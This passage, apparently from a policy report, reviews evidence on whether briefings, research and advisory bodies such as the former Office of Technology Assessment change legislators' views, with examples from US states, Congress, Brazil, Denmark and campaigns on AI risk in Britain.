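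### Who gives the briefing, and who hears about it

In 2016, Zelizer repeated the experiment with new bills and a second briefer, a disabled veteran who ran his own interest group. Both men used the same background material. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, reports that his own briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7. Each estimate has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Legislators may well discount an advocate who obviously wants the bill to pass, but the experiment is too small to prove it. In the 2016 data alone, even Zelizer's own briefings had no clear effect. He also did not watch the advocate's meetings, so he could not be sure that the advocate had kept to the material.

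The legislature was a good place to study cue-taking because most members shared a suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Zelizer could see whether a legislator's support changed when a suitemate was randomly assigned a briefing. The table combines both years.

| Who received the briefing | Rise in the legislator's cosponsorship | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the legislator | 4.5 points | 1.9 |
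| Only an office-mate | 3.5 points | 1.6 |
| Both | 11.8 points | 2.9 |

Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, estimates from these figures that for every ten legislators a briefing convinced, eight office-mates followed. In the interview, he gave a lower figure of about six in ten. The standard errors are large, so the true number could be well below five or above ten. The timing fits cue-taking, since office-mates changed their positions several weeks after the briefed legislators did. They followed only on bills that reached the floor, when they would soon have to vote. Zelizer cannot tell whether they discussed the bill or just saw a colleague's name on it.

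Members of Congress seem to follow colleagues who learn about a subject by working on it. In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong used data from 1979 to 2015 to study members who joined a committee mid-session because someone had died, resigned or moved. Mid-session appointments avoid the changes in agenda and balance of power that follow an election, when most committee seats change hands. Fong identified colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills and measured how often they voted with that member on the committee's subjects, before and after the appointment.

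These colleagues voted with the new committee member about four more times per session than they otherwise would have. They already agreed on 73 percent of votes, which limited how much agreement could rise. The effect was larger between members of different parties. Fong estimates that cues from all committee members together determine between 5.4 and 31.5 percent of votes in Congress. This range is so wide that cue-taking could be either a minor habit or one of the main ways members decide.

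The committee seats Fong studied were not assigned at random, and he assumed that members learn from committee work but did not test their knowledge. A committee seat also brings power over other members' bills, which could give colleagues a reason to cooperate. If expertise is the main cause, though, teaching one well-connected member about AI could affect many votes, so it would matter a great deal whether that member had learned the subject correctly.

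### Mayors and research findings

The best evidence that information can change a policy, and not only a politician's position, comes from local taxation in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a convention. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described randomised trials in which such letters had increased payment, and the mayors took home a printed summary.

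Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their town was sending reminder letters. About 32 percent of towns in the comparison group were sending them. Among mayors who attended, the session raised the chance that their town sent letters by 10 percentage points, which averages to about 3.8 points across everyone invited (0.379 × 10). A legislature that offers its members a voluntary briefing should likewise expect a smaller average effect across all members than among those who attend.

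One session still affected policy more than a year later, which is impressive, but reminder letters are cheap and easy to introduce, hardly anyone has a political reason to oppose them, and a mayor can start sending them without winning a vote. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have responded to the idea itself, or to a renewed interest in unpaid taxes, rather than to the research. They found no increase in financial incentives for paying on time, another common measure, which is some evidence against renewed interest as the explanation.

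In a separate experiment, the same researchers tested how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, handled evidence about programmes for young children. The officials estimated how much such a programme would help in their own town. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for a study's result, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result usually moved their estimate towards it, and moved it further when the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimate.

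Many officials understood that a large study is more precise, though they gave this less weight than standard probability theory would suggest. Their understanding is a better sign of skill with evidence than a mayor's use of reminder letters. The experiment measured their beliefs within minutes, so it does not show whether they would remember the lesson when someone later cited a small study to them.

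### Researchers in congressional offices

Max Crowley of Pennsylvania State University and colleagues tried working with congressional offices over a longer period. Their Research-to-Policy Collaboration asks the offices what they need to know, finds researchers who study it and helps the two groups stay in touch. In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis on policy for children and young people, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. The pilot lasted 230 days, and *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* reports that 37 percent of requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem and 23 percent for summaries of its causes. The pilot had no comparison group, so it mainly shows that congressional staff will use such a service if it is offered.

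The team followed it with a randomised trial in 2019, and reported in its evaluations that the programme increased the use of research in legislation. To measure this, the group developed a way of coding the text of bills and a survey of staff. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, by Long, Green and colleagues, reports giving the survey to 80 congressional employees. Counting research in a bill is more relevant to lawmaking than counting clicks, but a sponsor can cite a study in a bill whose contents were already settled, and a bill can follow the evidence closely without citing any. The survey relies on staff to report their own use of research.

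The programme's designers also ran the trial, so a replication by another team would be valuable. A similar service for AI and biotechnology would have to check the researchers' own interests more closely than in child policy.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, has briefed far more lawmakers on AI than any of these researchers did. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, covers late 2024 to May 2025. She judged that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were "only somewhat familiar with AI" and had mostly used a chatbot now and then for simple tasks. Their staff knew slightly more. This is her impression from conversation, not a test result, but it fits the pattern of lawmakers who use AI without knowing much about how it works.

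In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. The parliamentarians included members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked each to support a statement saying that experts and company heads think the risk of extinction from AI should be reduced, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI. By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians she had met had backed the statement, and by February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters.

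Some of these parliamentarians surely learned something. García Martínez writes that many welcomed the chance to ask basic questions and were surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. But the number of signatures measures agreement with ControlAI, not understanding. A member might understand the whole briefing and not sign because superintelligence seemed a distant worry, or understand little and sign out of trust in the visitor.

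García Martínez's method also relies heavily on authority. She opens with a list of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have signed a similar warning, because she thinks her own word would carry less weight. This is a reasonable way to show non-specialists that a concern is serious, though it does not teach them how to judge the next claim about AI. Goldman, too, counts agreement among other experts as a reason to trust an expert. García Martínez advises against dense technical detail, since members need points they can remember and repeat.

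The campaign also had no comparison group. Members who agree to a meeting about AI risk are likely to be more receptive than those who ignore the invitation, and AI was constantly in the news at the time. García Martínez herself credits the spread of deepfakes and the speed of AI development with some of the change. She also found that support became easier to win after the first 40 or 50 members had signed, when others could see trusted colleagues on the list. That is closer to the influence among office-mates in Zelizer's study than to learning in a class.

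A later assessment by lgonza and others on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reports 125 supporters and more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. About 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If each meeting was with one new politician, that makes roughly 80 signatures, and the other 45 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come from people who signed without a briefing or before it began.

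According to the assessment, ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate among nine British campaigns, with only about three people working on it. The table compares it with two of the others: Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on European Union membership. The yearly rates and the number of MPs for ControlAI are calculated from the assessment's figures.

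| Campaign | Time | All supporters | Per year | MPs only | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 125 | 94 | About 47 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | About 5.5 years | 246 | 45 | 192 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | About 12 months | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI's lead disappears if one counts only members of the House of Commons. Its result is still notable for a small group with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar cause, whereas the People's Pledge had famous backers and a sympathetic press. The assessment openly states that it is not independent. Its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. The assessment recommends giving ControlAI more money. It also compares only how quickly campaigns gained supporters, so even an independent version would not show what anyone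 had learned.

The campaign has since led to a proposed amendment, but not to a separate bill. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed the amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes, including superintelligent AI. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored the amendment, and the Commons had not considered it by early May.

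ControlAI helped draft the amendment, so it is a good example of the help lobbyists give their allies. It does not show how well the cosponsors understood the amendment. One could test that by asking them what the power could achieve if copies of a dangerous model were already running in other countries.

### Courses and lasting literacy

A course could teach legislators to ask such questions. Stanford University and MIT have taught AI to policymakers or their staff, and the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures modernise, trains them to use AI tools. None of the three appears to have published a study that tests participants before and after the course, or compares them with similar people who did not attend. Attendance figures and satisfied comments are poor substitutes for such a study. British MPs' confidence with numbers is often misplaced, which suggests that participants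 may misjudge how much they have learned.

A course with more applicants than places would not be especially difficult to evaluate. The organisers could draw lots for the places, then ask both groups six months later what an unfamiliar bill would do. The bill could, for example, require safety tests before a model's release but not cover later changes to the model. If the course raised the share of people who noticed this gap from 40 to 60 percent, a study with about 95 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Congressional staff would be easier to recruit than members and would probably use the knowledge more often.

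Testing legislators on an unfamiliar bill is essential, because a briefing on one bill can succeed without improving their ability to read the next. Zelizer saw no sign that his briefings changed legislators' support for bills he had not discussed with them, but he had designed the experiment on the assumption that the briefings would have no such effect. The mayors in Hjort's study remembered one useful policy for more than a year, but nobody checked whether they had become better at judging other policies.

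Legislators may instead need a lasting source of information. Before Zelizer arrived, the legislature he studied had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. The median House member cosponsored 12.5 percent of veterans' bills in the committee's last two-year term and 4.7 percent in the next, with no similar fall on other subjects. Other changes in those years may have contributed to the drop. But it was larger than the gain from Zelizer's briefings, and he had to prepare new ones for the next year's bills.

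## How party and values limit the effect of technical knowledge

Zelizer's briefings mostly concerned popular bills, so his results could all hold even if technical knowledge changes little once a subject has divided the parties.

Legislators may misread a fact because the correct reading is unwelcome, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. They may also understand it and still vote the other way because they care more about something else. Training might reduce misreading if it taught members to check the figures they like, but it would not remove a disagreement about aims. Voting records rarely show whether a legislator misread the facts or had different aims, but an experiment can if it asks a question with only one correct answer.

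### Danish councillors and two schools

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of Danish city councillors. The survey was emailed to all 2,445 councillors in November 2014, and 954 replied. It first asked whether public bodies or private companies are better at providing public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later, it showed some councillors invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and asked which school performed better.

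| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| Private school | 47 | 9 | 84% |

The councillors did not see the last column. Anyone who compared only the numbers of satisfied parents would choose the public school, but the private school satisfied a larger share. The researchers swapped the rows for some other councillors, so that the public school did better, and replaced the labels with "School A" and "School B" for others. The remaining councillors saw similar figures about road maintenance.

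Without the public and private labels, 73 to 77 percent of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no clear difference. With the labels, accuracy depended heavily on those views. Among councillors with the strongest views on either side, 84 to 98 percent answered correctly when the correct answer suited their views and 38 to 61 percent when it conflicted with them, about what guessing would produce. The pattern appeared even for road maintenance, though one of the two comparisons there was not statistically significant.

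Most councillors could evidently do the arithmetic, since they did it for School A. Perhaps they checked their first answer only when they disliked it, but the experiment cannot show how they reasoned. Baekgaard and colleagues also consider a more charitable explanation, that a councillor with good reasons to prefer public schools might sensibly give little weight to one survey of parents. The researchers think this less likely because they had asked councillors to judge only from the figures.

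They then tested whether more evidence would help. All the councillors saw success rates for two rehabilitation providers, covering one, three or five kinds of injury or operation. In every row, the better provider succeeded with about 83 percent of patients and the other with about 75 percent, so each extra row supported the same answer. The table shows the share of correct answers at the two ends of the scale, estimated from the published regression results.

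| Better provider | Rows of evidence | Councillors who favoured that type of provider | Councillors who favoured the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 | 77% | 49% |
| Private | 3 | 91% | 42% |
| Private | 5 | 92% | 42% |
| Public | 1 | 85% | 46% |
| Public | 3 | 86% | 44% |
| Public | 5 | 93% | 36% |

When the private provider did better, the gap between the two camps grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five, mostly because councillors who liked the answer found it more often. Those who disliked it did slightly worse, but their decline could be due to chance. When the private provider did better, the growth in the gap is statistically significant with five rows but not with three. When the public provider did better, it is not significant with either. Still, the results show no sign that more evidence narrowed the gap.

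A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed much the same bias as the councillors. A follow-up by Christensen and Moynihan, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found politicians more resistant than the public to attempts to reduce the bias. Training in statistics may not help either. Baekgaard and colleagues cite work by Dan Kahan in which people inclined to think a problem through showed more of this bias, especially if they were strong partisans. If that applies to legislators, a statistics course could make them better at defending what they already believe.

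The councillors had no "don't know" option and nobody to ask, and their answers had no consequences. A committee member with the same table could have an aide work out the percentages. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few Danish politicians could stay credible while denying unambiguous evidence for years, although their experiments lasted minutes and could not test this.

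### Science in congressional documents

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* is the largest study of how American parties use research. It covers 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched the references in these documents to a database of 122 million scientific publications to identify the papers each side cited.

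Both parties cite more science than they used to. The share of documents with at least one scientific reference roughly doubled, from under 20 percent in 1995 to over 35 percent in 2020. These published figures come from a statistical model rather than raw shares. An earlier draft by Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2024) described a sixfold increase, from 5 percent to nearly 30 percent.

The odds that a document cited science were nearly 1.8 times as high for committees under Democratic control as for those under Republican control. The difference in percentages is smaller. For example, if 20 percent of Republican committees' documents cited science, about 31 percent of Democratic committees' documents would. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it added an average of 196 scientific citations in the next two-year term. A committee's subjects stay broadly the same after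 such a change, so they cannot easily explain the increase.

Even on the same subject, the two sides often cite different research. Furnas and colleagues compared two think-tank papers on the minimum wage, one from each side. The left-leaning paper mostly cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning one mostly cited research on lost jobs. Together they cited 62 scientific papers, only one of which appeared in both. Both think tanks may have read the research correctly, because a higher minimum wage could reduce inequality and also eliminate some jobs. But a legislator who read only one of the papers would miss much of the research on the other effect.

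A later study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), looked for research that both sides use. Of 191,244 scientific papers, 6.7 percent had citations from both left and right, counting committees and think tanks together. Some papers would lack citations from both sides even by chance, because a paper cited once cannot have a citation from each side, and a paper cited by two documents has only a one-half chance if each document is equally likely to come from either party. To allow for this, Furnas and Wang shuffled the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations to each paper. In the shuffled data, 14.08 percent of papers had citations from both sides, so the real overlap is a little under half of what one would expect if party made no difference.

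The overlap was about half the expected level in economics, energy and pharmacology, but only 20 to 25 percent of it in computer science. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas says that science seems more partisan on more political topics, and contrasts tax policy with race and gender. Computer science does not fit this pattern well, because few people would call it more political than energy. The two sides may have been working on different computing questions. The congressional documents end with the Congress that finished in January 2021, before most AI bills existed, so the result does not measure how the parties treat AI research today.

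A citation doesn't prove that a legislator understood a paper or that the paper affected a decision. The gap between the parties was widest in committee meeting documents, which are mainly hearing transcripts and witness statements. A scientist who submits testimony with 40 references adds 40 citations to the committee's total, even if no member reads them. As with research cited in bills, a committee may add citations after settling its position, and it may cite a paper to attack it. Furnas accepts in Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026) that one side may sometimes cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably.

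Fewer citations do not mean less support for science. *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) examined 171 federal budget accounts for science and research from 1980 to 2020. The average account received about $150 million more a year when Republicans controlled the House, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added further controls.

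Trust may explain part of the citation gap. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others in public life, 96 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. A clearer summary of a field's findings will not persuade someone who doubts that the field is honest.

### The Senate votes on embryonic stem cells

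Votes on stem cells give some idea of what legislators did with the science, which citations don't show. Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them normally destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for research on existing cell lines, which are self-renewing colonies of cells. Four years later a senator told colleagues that only 22 of the expected 78 lines were available and that mouse cells had contaminated all 22, according to the Congressional Record (2005). Researchers could not use these lines in patients.

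These facts supported the case for the Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act of 2005, which would have extended funding to newer lines from embryos left over after fertility treatment. The Senate passed it by 63 votes to 37 in July 2006. Bush vetoed it, and the House vote to override him, 235 to 193, fell well short of the required two thirds, according to Vote Smart.

Jonah Ralston of the University of Wisconsin-Whitewater analysed the Senate vote and found that senators followed their own policy preferences rather than those of their constituents. Ralston also analysed exit polls from Missouri's 2006 ballot initiative on stem cell research and found that religious beliefs and views on abortion influenced citizens' votes most. The Senate analysis did not compare senators' preferences with their knowledge, so it does not prove that knowledge made no difference. A preference can rest partly on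 facts. Orrin Hatch opposed abortion but supported the bill, and one argument for it was that clinics would otherwise discard the embryos.

The Senate also passed a bill to support ways of obtaining similar cells without harming embryos, by 100 votes to 0, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 205*. All 37 opponents of the first bill voted for this one, which suggests that they objected on moral grounds to destroying embryos and not to stem cell research in general. They may also have wanted something to show patients' groups. A year earlier, the senator who described the contaminated lines had complained that rival bills were meant to draw votes away from the main one.

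Party explains only part of the Senate's 2007 vote on a new version. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 127* shows 17 Republicans in favor and 32 opposed, while Democrats backed it 44 to 2. Better knowledge of cell biology would probably have changed few of these votes, because senators on both sides could accept that the old lines were contaminated and still disagree about whether an embryo deserves protection. The British and Swiss votes on embryo research fit this explanation, since scientific training and education made no visible difference in them.

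### Early AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

AI started with an advantage over stem cells because for several years neither party had a settled position on it. Jacobson and colleagues studied the votes, hearings and debates on four state laws from 2019 to 2022. They conclude that deference to non-partisan experts was one of the things that helped the parties cooperate.

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. Representative Hartgen objected that the systems did not consider race or nationality, a defence lawyer called the danger theoretical, and legislators doubted that anyone could prove the software unbiased. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then dropped the bias requirement but kept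 a rule that the public could inspect how the software worked, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed this version unanimously.

A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union seems to have changed minds in Idaho by describing a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed the bill then took an interest, perhaps because the problem was no longer hypothetical. But the person who did most to shape the bill, Jeff Clayton, represented an industry with a stake in it. He ran a trade association for companies that insure bail, which lose business when courts release more people without it. He helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it.

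In Illinois, the parties cooperated on AI regulation without relying on experts. A 2019 bill required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. It left its House committee without debate or witnesses and passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Some Republicans voted against the amendment, although it contained no means of enforcement. The technology had hardly changed, but the amendment touched on a subject where the parties already disagreed.

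The two Colorado laws offer the best evidence for the value of neutral experts.

| | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic witnesses | None | Six, all in favour |
| Witnesses who opposed the bill or wanted major changes | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | A security trade association and the company Clearview AI |
| Organisations that would use the AI | United against the bill | Divided or absent |
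| Vote | Along party lines | Some Republicans in favour |

Several vocal opponents of the insurance law supported the facial recognition law, even though it was stricter in some ways, pausing new purchases by schools and police. The six academics may have persuaded them, but the laws also differed in many other ways. The insurance industry was well organised and had a lot to lose, while Clearview AI was a young company with little lobbying experience, and a police chiefs' association wanted a pause. Regulating the government's own use of AI may also appeal to Republicans more than regulating private business. With only two laws and at least four differences between them, nobody can tell how much the academics contributed.

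The study also covers only bills that became law, so it would miss any bill that failed despite excellent expert testimony. Its survey had a very low response rate but adds a little support. Republican and Democratic respondents were about equally willing to listen to academics on the ethics of AI, though Republicans ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice.

Jacobson and colleagues think that this early cooperation weakened as AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over, as companies coordinated their lobbying, and as legislators moved from notices and consent to firmer rules. They also expect deference to academics to fade as the risks feel more concrete. The change in Illinois fits this account. Their case studies end in 2022, so their account of later years is an interpretation. AI has also not become a wholly partisan subject, since the Senate voted almost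 unanimously in 2025 to let states keep enforcing their AI laws.

### When knowledge matters more

The best-supported condition is that legislators see few political cues. The Danish study assigned the labels at random, so the labels must have caused most of the difference in how councillors read the same numbers. But the labels were "public" and "private", not party names, and the task was to read a small table about schools or roads. It is reasonable to guess that hiding a sponsor's party would help American legislators read a clause on AI, but nobody seems to have tested this. A committee could apply the idea with little effort by asking its staff to describe what an amendment does before saying who proposed it.

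The evidence is weaker that knowledge matters more when a dispute is about a technical detail than when it is about a moral aim. The unanimous Senate vote and the Idaho amendment both fit this idea, but neither has a comparison group. Narrowing a bill to its technical part can also remove what mattered most. Idaho's public can inspect the software, but the law no longer requires anyone to show that it treats defendants fairly. In Illinois, Representative Flowers warned that notifying applicants would do nothing about discrimination and could give employers cover to use AI. The mRNA bills also showed that sponsors with a strong aim can care little about technical details.

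The evidence that knowledge matters more on new issues is the weakest, because it rests mainly on the four state laws. New issues also tend to have few organised lobbies, which may be why legislators cooperate on them, whatever they know. Illinois passed its first law on AI in hiring with hardly any discussion of the technology, so early agreement can also mean that nobody has examined the technology closely.

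On these grounds, technical advice has a better chance of influencing the gene synthesis bill S. 3741 than of influencing many AI bills. The bill has a sponsor from each party, and neither party has an obvious stake in whether screening starts at 50 nucleotides or 200. Whether Washington or the states should regulate AI already divides many legislators, and teaching them how models work is unlikely to settle it. But a member with a firm view on that question may have no view on whether a safety test should be repeated after a company retrains its model.

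## Whether advice bodies can stand in for lawmakers' own knowledge

A legislator with no view on whether a company should repeat a safety test after retraining its model could ask an adviser. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for questions of this kind in 1972 and closed it in 1995. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money. But the founders did not expect the OTA to do members' thinking for them. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher wanted members to be able "to ask sharper questions, demand more precise answers, to pose better alternatives". Both speeches appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history of the agency written for members considering reviving it.

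### How the office made an assessment

A technology assessment is a structured study, made for lawmakers, of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options. At OTA, the law limited who could start one. A committee chair could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's governing board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board, so an ordinary member who wanted a study had to persuade someone with that power.

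The board had six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, so winning an election gave a party no extra votes. The director also sat on the board but could not vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board approved major studies before work began.

Staff then planned the study, hired contractors for the parts they could not do themselves, and recruited an advisory panel of specialists and people with a stake in the subject. A panel on gene synthesis might have included a DNA supplier, a microbiologist who regularly orders genes, and someone who plans responses to biological attacks. Panel members criticised the plan and the drafts but did not vote on the conclusions, so a company with a seat on the panel could not veto a finding. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it requested. Outside reviewers checked the draft, and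 the finished report went to the committees that had requested it and usually to the public.

The report set out options without recommending one. On DNA orders, for example, it might have compared the costs and likely gaps of leaving screening voluntary, requiring it of companies that sell DNA, and requiring it of equipment makers as well. The National Academies, which also advise Congress, generally bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, thought many members would rather have the pros and cons and make up their own minds.

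A study that lists options without recommending one still involves value judgements, because somebody has to decide which options to include and which effects to count. A study of DNA screening that counted delays to laboratories but ignored their customers' privacy, for example, would favour some options over others. In a 2010 report for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove accused OTA of hiding such choices behind an appearance of objectivity.

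OTA produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, or some 34 a year, but that total includes background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, and Congress capped its permanent staff at 143.

### Polygraphs, from a report to a law

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to protect government secrets. The House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether the tests worked. OTA's review, published that November, found some evidence that polygraphs did better than chance in investigations of specific crimes, though with significant errors, but that research did not establish their validity for general employee screening.

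Part of the reason is the arithmetic of false positives, which most British MPs got wrong. In the ten field studies OTA reviewed, the tests correctly flagged 86.3 percent of guilty people on average and wrongly flagged 19.1 percent of innocent ones. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are leaking secrets. At those rates, it would flag about 9 leakers and about 1,900 innocent employees (9,990 × 0.191). The people tested in the field studies were criminal suspects, so the rates in an office might differ, but with so few leakers, innocent employees would far outnumber them among those flagged at almost any plausible error rate. OTA explained this to the committee in words, and a member who could not have worked it out alone could still follow it.

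Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stops most private employers from screening applicants and staff with lie detectors. It still lets them test an employee they reasonably suspect of involvement in a specific loss, such as a theft. OTA had drawn the same distinction between screening and investigation, and supporters of the ban cited its study.

The link between OTA's study and the Act is real but only moderately firm. Trade unions had campaigned against polygraph tests for years, medical and psychological associations criticised them, and many states already restricted them, so Congress might well have acted without OTA. The Act also exempts federal, state and local government, so the government screening that OTA had studied remained legal. Members accepted the science where it supported a law they were willing to pass but left the security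 agencies alone, perhaps because they thought catching one spy was worth many false alarms.

Biotechnology is a weaker example. OTA published *Mapping Our Genes*, its study of the proposal to read the whole human genome, in April 1988. By then the National Research Council had already recommended the project and Congress had begun to fund it, so OTA could at most have influenced how the project grew. The Congressional Research Service credits OTA with helping to shape laws on energy, health care and other subjects, but such claims are hard to test.

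### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising smaller government, and they wanted to start by cutting Congress's own budget. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), argued that it duplicated the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). But he also told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job," and called its staff good, solid professionals.

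OTA's studies commonly took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, complained in 2001 that too many arrived well after the decision. Such delays matter more when the technology changes quickly. The polygraph study was still useful after five years because lie detectors had hardly changed, but a two-year study of chatbots could be out of date by the time it appeared.

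The charge of bias centred on missile defence. In 1984 OTA published a paper by Ash Carter, which concluded that the near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles President Reagan hoped to build was too remote a prospect to base policy on. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan and reported that experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned Carter's technical accuracy. OTA's director asked three other analysts to review Carter's work. They backed him, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. A senator who knew no physics therefore had to choose between two sets of experts, which is the difficulty an advice body is supposed to remove. Yet the Heritage paper also praised OTA's independence and judged its quality control about as careful as that of its sister agencies.

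The political scientist Bruce Bimber offers a different explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). An adviser who serves only the president has an incentive to say what the president wants to hear. OTA answered to many committees and to both parties, any of which could hurt it, so its safest course was to avoid taking sides. Bimber argues that it largely did so, especially after its early years, when critics saw it as a vehicle for Senator Edward Kennedy. But this neutrality left it without passionate defenders. It worked mainly for committees, so most members rarely used it, whereas every office calls the Congressional Research Service. OTA was also small, which made it easy to cut when the new majority needed a visible cut to make.

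Packard's speech fits Bimber's account well, since someone who mainly objected to OTA's politics would hardly have praised its staff. The savings were also mostly symbolic, about 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. Still, years of complaints about bias may have made OTA an easier target, and one closure cannot show how much each cause contributed. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save OTA by proposing to cut its budget to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. According to the Senate committee's report on the bill, the House adopted a transfer. The committee thought the merger would harm the research service, and the final act omitted the transfer.

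### What exists now

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019, the House approved $6 million to do so, but the final spending act left the money out.

Packard had predicted that other agencies would take over the work, and for a long time they did little of it. Congress briefly turned to the National Academies more often. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 analysts, which has since grown to more than 100 people. The team publishes long assessments with policy options, including one in 2025 on the environmental and human effects of generative AI, and two-page notes for staff with little time.

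The team is vulnerable because its funding depends on how Congress views the rest of GAO. In 2025 GAO was investigating whether the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld funds that Congress had approved, and found that in some cases it had. That summer the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million, but the act that became law in November left it roughly unchanged. If the cut had passed, analysts who study AI and biotechnology could have lost their jobs over a dispute unrelated to their work.

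Britain and Germany built their offices while OTA was still open, and both have outlived it.

| Body | Who chooses the subjects | Who does the work | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1972–1995 | Committee chairs, its board and its director | Staff, contractors and outside panels | Long study with options |
| GAO's technology team, since 2019 | Mainly committees, and GAO itself | GAO staff, with outside experts | Long study with options, or a two-page note |
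| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989 | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Staff and visiting doctoral students | Briefing of about four pages |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, since 1990 | The research committee, on proposals from across parliament | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract | Long study |

The British office interviews specialists, has others review each draft, and writes for non-specialists. Its briefings have covered human gene editing and ways of explaining what a machine-learning system does. A short briefing is more likely to reach an MP before a debate, but it has less room for the details on which a clause in a bill may depend. In Germany, one member from each parliamentary group helps oversee the studies, and the groups try to agree on subjects. This gives opposition parties a reason to protect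 the office, whose researchers work under contract rather than as parliamentary staff. Neither office has faced anything like the American cuts of 1995, so it is hard to say whether they have survived because of their design or because of a calmer political setting.

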